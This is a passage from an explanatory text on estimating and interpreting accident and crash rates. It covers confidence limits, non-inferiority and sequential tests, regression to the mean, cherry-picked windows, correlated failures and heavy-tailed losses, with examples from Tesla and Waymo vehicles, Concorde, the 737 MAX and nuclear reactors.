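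Only the cars in the first row have complete mileage, and their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The interval for the ratio runs from 1.02 to 2.5, so the increase is just statistically significant. (The separate 95% intervals for the two rates overlap, from 0.52 to 1.08 and from 0.93 to 1.55. People often take an overlap to mean that there is no significant difference, but the interval for the ratio is the right one to check.)

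This increase isn't good evidence that Autosteer caused crashes either. The first row contains 13% of the cars, and they weren't a random sample. The data leave out cars wrecked before Autosteer became available, which lowers the earlier crash rate. Quality Control Systems Corp. also found that cars driven further were less likely to have had an airbag crash, an odd result that may point to errors even in these records. The firm suggests that NHTSA should have compared the cars with the same models without Autopilot.

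By 2018, NHTSA was calling its own analysis "cursory." When the reanalysis appeared, the agency told Autocar it was reviewing the report with interest. The data support no firm conclusion about whether Autosteer makes driving safer or more dangerous.

### When "no significant difference" hides a danger

A test can also mislead when it finds no significant difference. Ezra Hauer, a road-safety researcher, describes three such cases in *The harm done by tests of significance* (2004). One concerns letting drivers turn right at a red light. Before Virginia generally allowed this, researchers compared crashes at 20 intersections before and after drivers could do so. Injury crashes rose from 43 to 60.

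If the traffic was the same in both periods, each of the 103 crashes had an even chance of falling in either one. A split at least as uneven as 43 to 60 would then occur about 11% of the time, so the increase was not statistically significant. In its report on the study, the Virginia Highway & Transportation Research Council recommended the rule and saw "no significant hazard to motorists or pedestrians."

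The crash rate had risen by 40%, with an interval from 7% lower to about 110% higher. The study was therefore consistent with both no effect and twice as many injuries. It was too small to tell them apart, so it was a mistake to read its result as evidence that the rule was harmless.

Other studies of the rule had similar results. For four of them, the table shows the number of crashes expected without the rule and the number counted. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable each count is if the rule raises crashes by 10% than if it has no effect.

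| Expected crashes | Counted crashes | Likelihood ratio for a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 287 | 313 | 3.1 |
| 74 | 92 | 3.9 |
| 81 | 87 | 1.2 |

Each ratio is weak evidence by itself, but ratios from independent studies can be multiplied. Together, these four counts are about 22 times as probable under a 10% rise as under no effect, if we treat the expected numbers as exact. Someone who tested each study separately could easily have dismissed most of them.

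In *The harm done by tests of significance*, Hauer says that testing each study as if nothing were already known is like firing lead shot at a battleship. He had made the argument two decades earlier, calling the habit "a self-inflicted learning disability" because knowledge about road safety comes slowly from small, noisy experiments (Hauer, 1983). He recommends estimates, likelihoods and Bayesian methods, which let evidence accumulate.

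By 2004 he had concluded that significance tests were unfit for use. The right-turn case does not require so strong a conclusion. The test correctly showed that chance could explain the increase, and the mistake was to conclude from this that the rule was safe. Publishing the interval next to the test result would have made that mistake much harder to make.

The same care applies to driverless cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) analysed 56.7 million miles and found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 types of crash. For some types, this is weak evidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers. Even in Waymo's latest data, its cars have had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, against 13 expected at the human rate. The true rate could be anywhere from 68% lower than the human rate to 31% higher.

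The evidence is much better for crashes between vehicles at intersections. The 2025 paper found that Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes of this kind than the benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%. By June 2026, Waymo had had 15 of these crashes, compared with 404 expected. That is still 96% fewer, and the interval had narrowed to about 94% to 98%.

### Showing that a system is not much worse

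*Significance Testing Cuts Both Ways* (Harshman, 2004), a reply to Hauer, argued that researchers should have to support a claim of "no difference" as firmly as a claim of a difference. Medical researchers do something similar with non-inferiority tests, which check whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the old one.

The researcher chooses a margin, the largest increase in risk that would be acceptable. For example, a regulator might allow a fleet to have up to 10% more injury crashes than human drivers. The test assumes that the fleet is worse than that, and the company must supply enough evidence to reject that assumption. To do so, the upper limit of the confidence interval for the ratio of the fleet's crash rate to the human rate must be below 1.1. A small study now makes the test harder for the company to pass, because it produces a wide interval.

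Virginia's study would have failed this test with a margin of 10%, meaning that the state would accept up to 10% more injury crashes at these intersections in return for shorter waits. The upper limit was a ratio of about 2.1, so the study could not rule out an increase of about 110%.

The margin largely determines how much driving the test needs. The next table assumes a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers, a 5% chance of wrongly passing a fleet at the margin, and 80% power. It uses RAND's benchmark for deaths and Waymo's for injury crashes.

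| Largest acceptable rate | Expected events | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% above human drivers | 650 | 60 billion | 170 million |
| 50% above | 32 | 2.9 billion | 8.4 million |
| Twice as high | 10 | 890 million | 2.6 million |

A narrow margin for deaths is therefore no easier to meet than RAND's test of a 20% improvement, which takes 11 billion miles. A margin is much easier to meet if the fleet is safer than human drivers. A fleet with half the human death rate would need about 560 million miles to show that it was less than 50% worse than human drivers, and 1.8 billion to show that it was better.

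Someone accountable to the people at risk, not the company, should choose the margin before seeing the results. Almost any fleet would pass with a wide enough margin. If human drivers in a state have 10,000 injury crashes a year, a 10% margin could mean accepting 1,000 more each year.

Careless measurement can also help a fleet pass a non-inferiority test. Suppose a fleet has 30% more injury crashes per mile than human drivers but fails to record a quarter of them. Its recorded rate would be 2.5% below the human one, and with enough miles it would pass a test with a 10% margin. An auditor therefore needs to check the crash reports as closely as the statistics.

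If a company compares each software version with the previous one and accepts a crash rate up to 10% higher each time, ten updates could raise the rate to 2.6 times its original level without any version failing the test. Comparing every version with the same human benchmark would prevent this.

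## Reading short windows, trends and streaks

Tesla began selling rides in self-driving taxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee on board who could stop the car. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, counted nine crashes between July and November in Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Using a chart published by Tesla, it estimated that the taxis had driven about 500,000 miles, which gives a rate of 18 crashes per million miles. The exact 95% limits for a count of nine are 4.1 and 17.1, so the true rate could be from about 8 to 34 crashes per million miles.

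Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, compared the robotaxis' crash rate with a human rate of one crash per 500,000 miles. But the human rate covers only crashes reported to police, while Tesla's list includes a bump at 6 mph in reverse. Other writers used the same nine crashes to ask whether Tesla's cars were getting safer.

### Two crashes, then five

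Of the nine crashes, three happened in July, none in August, four in September, and one each in October and November. Boshouwers suggested in *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that the low count for the last two months could be a sign of progress. Tesla then reported five more crashes for December and January, which brought the total to 14, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* concluded that the cars were getting worse.

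Suppose the cars drove equally far in both two-month periods and their true crash rate stayed the same. Each of the seven crashes would then have had an even chance of falling in either period. A split at least as uneven as two and five would happen 45% of the time, so these counts are no evidence of a change.

But the mileage may not have been equal, and the published totals conflict. Jalopnik used about 800,000 miles for the whole period to January. In late January, Tesla reported a total of just over 600,000 paid miles (Tesla North, *Tesla Q4 Earnings*, 2026). Fortune (2026) gave about 700,000 paid miles through November and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January. The table uses each set of figures to compare the first nine crashes with the last five.

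| Miles by November, then by January | Crashes per million miles to November | Crashes per million miles afterwards | Chance of five or more late crashes at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000, then 800,000 | 18 | 17 | 65% |
| 500,000, then 600,000 | 18 | 50 | 7% |
| 700,000, then 800,000 | 13 | 50 | 2% |

The crash rate didn't change with the first set of figures, but nearly quadrupled with the last. Paid miles also leave out driving without passengers. At least two of the crashes happened with no passengers on board, while a remote employee was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Until Tesla publishes its full mileage by month, neither claim about the trend has much support.

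Late reports and revisions make short windows even harder to read, because the most recent months in a crash file like this will usually look safer than they were. In late October 2025, Electrek calculated a rate of one crash per 62,500 miles over 250,000 miles, which implies four crashes. Its later list has seven crashes by the end of September alone, which would have made the rate at least 75% higher. Jalopnik notes that Tesla first reported one July crash as property damage only, then changed the report in December to an injury that needed hospital treatment.

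### More crashes but also more miles

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an article in an independent newsletter, counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026. Tesla began removing employees from its cars in January 2026, and 24 of the crashes involved cars with no employee on board. There were three of these driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The article treats the increase as a sign that the cars had become less safe.

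The fleet was also growing very quickly. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported that it had driven 380,000 miles without an employee on board by 22 July. In early September, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported a total of 1 million, and Motorhead puts the total at nearly 2 million by the end of that month.

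If the cars drove at a steady pace between the July and September announcements, they had covered about 510,000 miles by the end of July. That would mean nine crashes in those miles and 15 in the next 1.5 million, a drop from 18 to 10 per million miles. Even this drop could easily be luck, because at a constant rate nine or more of the 24 crashes would come that early about 13% of the time. Over the whole driverless record, the rate is 12 crashes per million miles, with confidence limits of about 8 and 18. Most of the crashes were probably minor, since the median speed before the crash was 1 mph across all 43 reports, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

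In December 2026 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this included supervised driving or earlier tests, so dividing the 43 crashes by that figure would not give a reliable crash rate.

### Concorde before and after July 2000

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, entered service in January 1976 and had no fatal accident for more than 24 years. On 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal on a runway in Paris, caught fire and crashed, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. That single crash moved Concorde's fatal accident rate from the lowest of any airliner to among the highest.

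Airlines only ever operated 14 Concordes, which had made roughly 80,000 flights by that day. The world's jets made more flights than that on an average day in 2025.

| Date | Fatal accidents | Rate per million flights | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 46 |
| 26 July 2000 | 1 | 12.5 | 0.3 to 70 |

The two intervals overlap almost completely. If an ordinary airliner of the time had one fatal accident per million flights, it would have a 92% chance of completing 80,000 flights without one. An aircraft ten times as dangerous would still have a 45% chance. Concorde's 24 years without a fatal accident were therefore weak evidence that it was safer than other airliners, and they did not justify calling it the safest.

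The crash was weak evidence about the accident rate, but better evidence than the years without an accident. Exactly one accident in 80,000 flights is about five times as probable if the true rate is ten per million flights as it is if the rate is one per million. Someone who had thought those two rates equally likely should then have thought the higher one was probably right. But the observed rate, which rose from zero to 12.5 per million with that one crash, was a poor estimate of the true rate.

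### Rates calculated right after an accident

People tend to ask for an accident rate just after an accident, which is when the rate looks worst. If an analyst waits for the kth accident, and then divides k by the exposure so far, the result is too high by an average factor of

k / (k − 1)

A rate calculated just after the fifth accident is 25% too high on average, and one calculated just after the second is twice the true rate. Just after the first accident, the average is infinite because that accident occasionally happens almost immediately. Leaving the last accident out of the count, but keeping all the exposure, removes the bias. This correction would return Concorde's rate to zero, so with a single accident it is better to publish the confidence limits.

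Companies are tempted to read too much into a short period without accidents. In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief told investors that the driverless cars had covered 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton reported. Motorhead's figures include nine driverless crashes from May to July, so the claim depends on what "notable" means. If it means that someone was injured, human drivers would also have had no such crashes over that distance about 30% of the time, since Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin implies an average of about 1.2.

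A month later, *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) covered mid-June to mid-July, when the only two crashes involved human drivers who hit a stopped or parked Tesla. Suppose the fleet causes an average of 1.5 crashes a month. It will cause none in about 22% of months, and it has a 95% chance of at least one such month in a year. If the company publicises only those months, it will almost always have good news to report each year. In August, the fleet had nine crashes, regardless of who caused them.

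### Start dates chosen afterwards

A company can also choose where its record begins. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes a safety page on which Tesla counts from 22 January 2026, when it began removing employees from the cars. The page covers only driving without an employee on board, so it leaves out the 19 crashes that Motorhead counts in cars that had one. The date is reasonable because driving without an employee is a different activity, but a reader should still ask whether Tesla would have chosen it if the earlier record had been better.

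By 18 October the page showed 3.1 million miles with no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. At those rates, the chances of seeing none are about 0.01%, 1.7% and 59%, respectively. The zero for pedestrians and cyclists is therefore very weak evidence. The zero for injuries would be strong evidence if the human estimate used the same definition, but Tesla counts only people hurt in crashes where its car made the first contact.

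The rule of three can fail when someone chooses the start date to flatter the record. One of the chemical plants with a steady two accidents a year will have about 20 in ten years, and its longest gap without an accident will typically last about 21 months. If the manager applies the rule to that gap, she gets an upper limit of 1.7 accidents a year, which is lower than the true rate. The rule works only if she chooses the period without looking at the accidents. If she chose a 21-month period that way, there would be only a 3% chance that it contained no accidents.

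The same problem can make a safe system look dangerous. A critic who chooses a window that starts just before a cluster of crashes and ends just after it will find a high rate in almost any long record. A fair test of a suspected cluster uses data from after somebody first noticed it.

### Looking again and again

Suppose a regulator compares a fleet with its benchmark every month and will announce a difference as soon as a test reaches the 5% level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every test. In 1969, the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how fast it grows when the data accumulate in equal steps and follow a normal distribution.

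| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The totals grow more slowly than they would for independent tests, because each look includes all the earlier data. The numbers differ somewhat when counts are small, but the problem is the same. If the regulator keeps looking indefinitely, a false alarm becomes practically certain.

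Checking the data repeatedly does no harm if nobody acts on the results or publishes them selectively. A safety engineer should look at every crash as it comes in, since a single report may reveal a faulty brake. But she can't treat the first alarming month as if it were the only one she had checked.

### Regression to the mean

Highway departments usually treat a junction after it has had an unusually bad year. A bad year is partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat, so crashes tend to fall afterwards whatever the department does (regression to the mean).

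Suppose that similar junctions average two crashes a year and that one of them has five. To predict its crashes next year, we need to know how much the true rates differ between junctions. If every junction had a true rate of 2, the yearly counts would follow a Poisson distribution with a variance of 2. If the actual variance is 3, the excess of 1, called overdispersion, estimates the variance of the true rates.

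A gamma prior with mean a/b has variance a/b². Setting these to two and one gives a = 4 and b = 2. With this prior, the expected count for the junction next year is

(4 + 5) / (2 + 1) = 3

A fall from five crashes to three is a 40% reduction without any treatment. The three is also a weighted average of the two crashes at similar junctions, with a weight of two-thirds, and the junction's own five, with a weight of one-third.

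Statisticians call this an empirical Bayes estimate because the prior comes from data on other sites. The *Highway Safety Manual* recommends the method, and Hauer did much to establish it in road safety.

The effect is large enough to make a useless treatment look very successful. Among 1,000 such junctions, about 46 will have exactly five crashes in a year, or 230 in total. The next year, with no treatment, those 46 should have about 138. If the highway department had painted a blue stripe at each one, with no effect on safety, it could mistakenly credit the stripes with preventing 92 crashes.

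Choosing sites from a longer record reduces the problem. A junction with 15 crashes in three years also averages five a year, but its estimate is (4 + 15) / (2 + 3) = 3.8, so the expected fall is 24% instead of 40%.

The correction's accuracy depends on how similar the comparison sites are. If a junction is on a fast, busy road and the analyst compares it with quiet ones, the expected count will be too low, and a good treatment may appear to do nothing. Engineers therefore usually adjust the prior mean for traffic and layout before applying the formula.

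Britain's speed cameras show how much correcting for regression to the mean can matter. Many were installed at sites with a recent history of serious crashes. The government's four-year evaluation, published by Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues in 2005, found 42% fewer people killed or seriously injured at camera sites, without that correction. An appendix applied the empirical Bayes method to a group of urban sites where fatal and serious crashes had fallen by roughly half. It attributed most of the fall to regression to the mean and some to the national trend, which left a reduction of about 10% for the cameras, or about a fifth of the apparent effect.

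Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2005), in *Are speed enforcement cameras more effective than other speed management measures?*, corrected for the same problem on 30 mph roads and still estimated that cameras had reduced injury crashes of all severities by 22%. They estimated that speed humps and similar measures had reduced them by 44%.

### Fixed dates, rolling averages and sequential tests

The simplest remedy is to set the dates of each reporting period in advance. A company that publishes its crash rate for every calendar quarter can't pick out a month without crashes or start counting just after one. It should also allow time for late reports before publishing, and correct earlier quarters if more arrive afterward.

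A rolling average, such as the accident rate over the latest five years, reduces the influence of a single good or bad year, but it can also create misleading trends. Suppose a plant has seven accidents in one year and two in each of the next five. Its five-year average is three at the end of the fifth year and two at the end of the sixth, when the bad year is no longer included. The average has fallen by a third, although the plant had the same number of accidents in both of those years. Neighbouring five-year averages also share four years of data, so three increases in a row are much weaker evidence than they seem.

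Anyone who needs to look continually can use a sequential test, a method that Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. It sets a stricter standard of evidence to allow for the repeated looks. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a fleet has half the injury crashes of human drivers or the same number. If human drivers would have had E crashes over the fleet's mileage, and the fleet has had k, the likelihood ratio in favour of the safer rate is

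e^(E/2) / 2^k

The exponential grows with every mile, and each crash halves the ratio. If the fleet is really no safer than human drivers, the chance that this ratio will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the regulator checks. She can therefore declare the fleet safer as soon as it does. Solving for E gives

E = 6.0 + 1.39k

With Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet with no injury crashes would pass after 1.6 million miles. Each injury crash would add about 370,000 miles to that distance. A fleet that really had half the human rate would need 5.2 million miles on average to pass.

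A test that allows checking the results at any time requires more data. If a fleet has no crashes, a single check on a date fixed in advance can rule out the human rate once three crashes would have been expected at that rate, half as many as this test requires. The test is also designed to detect an improvement of a particular size, and a fleet only 20% safer than human drivers would probably never pass it.

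### How long the window should be

A longer window gives more events and therefore narrower limits, but the system may have changed during that time. Engineers lined Concorde's fuel tanks and fitted stronger tyres before it returned to service in November 2001, so its earlier 24-year record does not cover the modified aircraft.

Tesla's robotaxis changed much faster. By July 2026, paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in them, but only 380,000 without an employee on board, according to The Standard. A crash rate for all those miles would mostly describe cars with an employee ready to intervene. The company then added a new vehicle, the Cybercab. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) links the Cybercab to four driverless crashes in its first two months and notes that Tesla dropped an 11 p.m. curfew on its driverless Cybercab service in Austin.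 Combining data from before and after these changes gives a longer record, but it is hard to say which system that record describes.

Suppose the old version of a fleet's software had 16 crashes in 4 million miles and the new version has had 2 in its first million.

| Data used for the new version | Crashes per million miles | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| New version only | 2.0 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| Both versions together | 3.6 | 2.1 to 5.7 |

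If the two versions are equally safe, the new one would have two or fewer of the 18 crashes about 27% of the time, so we can't tell from these data whether one is safer. Pooling them gives narrower limits only by assuming that the update didn't change safety, and people often want to find out whether it did.

A compromise is to give the old record less weight. At a quarter of its full weight, 16 crashes in 4 million miles become four crashes in 1 million, which can serve as a gamma prior for the new version. Adding the new version's two crashes in 1 million miles gives an estimate of (4 + 2) / (1 + 1) = 3 crashes per million miles. As the new version drives further, its own record counts for more. Once it has driven 10 million miles, the old record, still counted as 1 million miles, would be only a tenth as large.

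The weight is a judgement about how much the update changed. A new voice for the passenger announcements should leave the old record at nearly full weight, while replacing the software that detects pedestrians might justify starting again. The company knows the most about the change, but it also benefits from choosing a low weight if the old record is bad and a high weight if it is good. It should therefore state the weight when it releases the update, before the new version has a crash record.

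## Allowing for linked accidents and rare disasters

The Poisson limits are too narrow when accidents share a cause. For example, a fleet of driverless taxis might have ten crashes in a year from only two causes, with five on one icy morning and five on the afternoon after a bad map update.

### How much linked accidents are worth

Statisticians measure the link between two outcomes by their correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. Suppose m cars face the same conditions, the crash count of each has variance v, and any two counts have correlation ρ. The variance of the total is then

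mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the accident counts of m cars each have variance v, and any two counts have correlation ρ. The variance of the total would be mv if the cars were independent, and the correlation multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of events by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent events that would carry about as much information.

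The taxi crashes came in fully linked groups of five, so m = 5, ρ = 1 and the factor is 5. The ten crashes therefore carry about as much information as two, and the relative error rises from 32% to 71%. The exact 95% limits for ten independent crashes are 4.8 and 18.4 crashes. For two independent groups, the limits are 0.24 and 7.22 groups, or 1.2 and 36 crashes if every group has five.

Even a weak correlation matters when many units share it. If 1,000 cars have a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 11, and they carry as much information as 91 independent cars. A million such cars would be equivalent to slightly fewer than 100 independent cars, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

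Analysts rarely know ρ. The simplest remedy is to group the accidents by cause and count the groups. Analysts can also compare the variance of past monthly counts with their mean. If the counts average 2 and have a variance of 6, the variance is inflated by a factor of about 3, and an approximate interval should be about 1.7 times (the square root of 3) as wide as one that assumes independent accidents.

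### One fault in every aircraft

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Every MAX had this software, and regulators grounded the whole fleet of nearly 400.

The fleet had made roughly half a million flights. At IATA's rate for 2012 to 2016, one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights, it would have had less than a 1% chance of two or more fatal crashes.

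Whether the two 737 MAX crashes count as one event or two depends on the question. A passenger deciding whether to board an unmodified MAX should count two, because a bad sensor on one aircraft doesn't make a bad sensor on another more likely. But someone who wants to know how often new airliners have a fatal design fault should count one, because both crashes involved the same faulty design. With twice as many aircraft, there might have been four crashes before the grounding, but they would still be evidence about only one design.

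Suppose one new design in 20 has a hidden fault that causes four crashes per million flights, and the others never crash. An insurer that covers 10 million flights should expect two crashes on average. If all the flights use one design, there is a 95% chance of no crashes and a 5% chance of about 40. A clean record would show that this design is probably sound, but it would give almost no evidence about the next one. An insurer would learn much more about new designs in general if the same number of flights were spread over 20 designs.

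Identical units are even less informative when the trigger reaches all of them at once. If a program can't handle 29 February, a thousand copies of it will run normally on the 28th and all fail the next day. Copies of an AI system can also share a flaw that shows up in all of them at once, and hundreds of agents may act together in one incident.

### When a few accidents do most of the harm

The harm from accidents can vary enormously. A common model for this is the Pareto distribution, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe incomes. If u is the smallest harm in the record, the chance that an accident causes more than x is

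P(X > x) = (u/x)^α

The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly large accidents become rare. Accidents at least ten times as bad are a hundred times rarer if α is 2, but only ten times rarer if α is 1. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. For α above 1, the average harm is αu/(α − 1).

Suppose the smallest accident costs $20 million and α is 1.2. Half of all accidents cost less than $36 million, but the average is $120 million. The share of the total cost that comes from the worst fraction p of accidents is

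p^((α − 1)/α)

so the worst 1% cause 46% of the cost. A record of 20 accidents has an 82% chance of containing none of that 1%, and the average cost in such records is typically only about $65 million. A short record therefore usually makes accidents look cheaper than they are. Occasionally it includes a disaster and makes them look far more expensive.

| Exponent α | True mean | True variance | The average as the record grows |
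|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | Finite | Finite | Settles; halving the error takes about 4 times as many accidents |
| Between 1 and 2 | Finite | Infinite | Settles slowly; at 1.2, halving the error takes about 64 times as many |
| 1 or below | Infinite | Infinite | Keeps rising; at 0.55, ten times as many accidents typically raise it more than sixfold |

The average cost of an accident can be infinite even though every accident has a finite cost. With an exponent of 1, accidents costing $1 billion to $10 billion are ten times rarer than those costing $100 million to $1 billion but ten times as expensive, so the two ranges add the same amount to the average. Every further tenfold range adds that amount again, so the total has no limit. With a smaller exponent, each range adds more than the one before.

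An accident can't destroy more than what exists, so the true average damage must be finite. But that average depends on the largest possible accident, which has probably not happened yet.

### Counting core melts

Nuclear power has both problems, because one cause can damage several reactors and a few accidents account for most of the harm. In *How safe is nuclear power?*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated the accident rate from past events. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no public list of accidents, so they used lists from the Guardian and Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher.

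Rose and Sweeting set out the calculation in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*. They count core melts, in which the fuel overheats and melts, in reactors built to supply power. They exclude military and experimental reactors, which leaves four accidents, at Chapelcross in Scotland (1967), Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). Three reactors melted at Fukushima, but they count as one accident because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

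The world's power reactors had four core-melt accidents in 14,766 reactor-years of operation by the end of 2011. That is one per 3,700 reactor-years, with 95% limits of one per 1,442 and one per 13,548. At that rate, 443 reactors would have an expected 3.0 core melts in 25 years, with limits of 0.82 and 7.7. The actual number would also vary by chance.

Fukushima should count as one accident when estimating how often serious accidents happen, but exposure should then be measured in site-years rather than reactor-years, because a tsunami threatens a whole site. If sites had two reactors on average, the rate would be about one accident per 1,800 site-years.

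Other counts use different definitions. World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* counts only two major accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in over 20,000 reactor-years. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes any damage to a reactor core and lists ten events, with Fukushima counted as a single event. The book chapter *General Conclusions* counts 11 core melts.

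| Event | Count | Reactor-years | One per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major accident (World Nuclear Association) | 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Core melt in a power reactor (Rose and Sweeting) | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 |
| The same, counting each Fukushima reactor | 6 | 14,766 | 2,500 |
| Any core damage (Visualizing Energy) | 10 | 19,000 | 1,900 |
| Core melt (*General Conclusions*) | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |

The highest rate is nearly eight times the lowest, mostly because of what each source counts as an event.

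Rose and Sweeting's period also ends in the year of an accident. If we correct for this by leaving Fukushima out of the count, the rate is one core melt per 4,900 reactor-years. If we instead extend the record to 20,000 reactor-years, which adds no core melts, the rate is one per 5,000. The extra 5,000 or so reactor-years are only weak evidence of improvement, because even at Rose and Sweeting's original rate there was about a 24% chance of no core melt in that time.

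### The engineers' estimates

Nuclear engineers usually estimate the risk of a core melt by probabilistic safety assessment. They list the ways a melt could happen, estimate the probability of each failure involved, and add up the results. The US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Rose and Sweeting report that later American and German studies gave averages from one in 250,000 to one in 2,900, depending on the plant.

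If every reactor in the world had a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year, the chance of four or more core melts by 2011 would have been about 0.7%. At one in 100,000, it would have been about one in 57,000. The world's reactors were therefore almost certainly more dangerous, on average, than either assumed risk implies.

But the 1975 study covered American reactors, which have run for 3,731 reactor-years and had one of the four core melts. At the study's estimated rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 17%, so the estimate could still be right for American reactors. Many assessments also cover only faults that start inside the plant during normal operation. Such an assessment could be correct about pumps and valves and still leave out a tsunami like the one that destroyed the Fukushima plant.

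### The cost of nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, counted a much wider range of events. They defined an accident as any unintentional event at a nuclear energy facility that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. The definition covers the whole fuel cycle, including mines and fuel transport. They found 174 events with a known cost and expressed all the harm in 2013 dollars, adding $6 million for each death.

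Small accidents often go unreported, so the analysis focuses on those costing at least $20 million. These became less frequent from the 1970s. Since Chernobyl, their rate has been roughly steady at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one accident a year worldwide. The median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier. Its Pareto exponent is about 0.55, which implies an infinite mean.

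To get a finite average loss, we have to assume a maximum loss per accident. Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average of about $1.5 billion a year, with a standard deviation of $8 billion, if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and an average of $5.5 billion if an accident could cost ten times as much. (For the higher maximum, their formula gives about $4 billion with an exponent of 0.55 and one accident a year.) We can't tell from the accident record which maximum is right.

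Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, extended the data to 216 events, of which 104 cost at least $20 million. With 388 reactors operating, they estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. In their earlier paper, they had estimated a 50% chance every 50 years.

These forecasts are very sensitive to the exponent. With 0.003 accidents per reactor-year, an exponent of 0.5 implies an accident as costly as Fukushima about every 80 years. An exponent of 0.6 implies one about every 190 years, and 0.7, which an earlier study found, implies one about every 480. The relative error of an estimated exponent is about 1/√k, where k is the number of accidents used to estimate it, and the first paper had only 59 accidents of the relevant size after 1980. Chance alone therefore gives a range of roughly 35 to 430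 years between accidents as costly as Fukushima.

The costs are uncertain too. The first paper's figures imply that Chernobyl cost roughly $30 billion. *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016) reproduces the later list, which gives $259 billion for Chernobyl and $166 billion for Fukushima. Together, these two accidents cost five times as much as all the other events, so revising the estimate for one of them can change the result more than adding dozens of new records.

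The researchers also suspect that the worst accidents are what Sornette calls "dragon-kings", extreme events that don't follow the same distribution as smaller ones. Once an accident passes a certain point, further failures may make it run out of control. Four radiation releases stand apart from the rest, with a p-value of 0.04. For costs, the first paper's test gave a p-value of about 0.1, which is weak evidence. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes more firmly that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings. If so, a curve fitted to smaller accidents will understate the risk of the largest ones, but with so few of these accidents, it is hard to be confident that they form a separate class.

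### Learning and changed designs

Supporters of nuclear power object that past accidents happened in reactors unlike those operating today. The Chernobyl reactor had no containment building to hold in radioactive material. After Three Mile Island, operators introduced full control-room simulators and new emergency instructions, and after Fukushima, designers worked on cooling that lasts longer without mains or generator power. Sauvons le Climat's *Should We Do Without Nuclear Power for Fear of an Accident?* argues that accidents depend on each country's regulation and on how its reactors are designed and run. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) cites engineering estimates that core damage has become less likely from the first generation of reactors to the third.

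Rose and Sweeting looked for this learning in the accident record. The Guardian's list showed no clear trend. In Sovacool's longer list, the rate of accidents of all sizes fell by a statistically significant amount, from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. The industry's total operating experience grew more than 150-fold in that time, so a fall of 60% seems modest. But the list is probably incomplete. It has 54 American accidents, when about 15 would fit the pattern in other countries, and better reporting over the years could hide some of the improvement.

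Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same difficulty with every client who learns from accidents, yet still find regular patterns in the losses. They also found that the improvements after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made accidents less costly or less frequent but did not remove the heavy tail.

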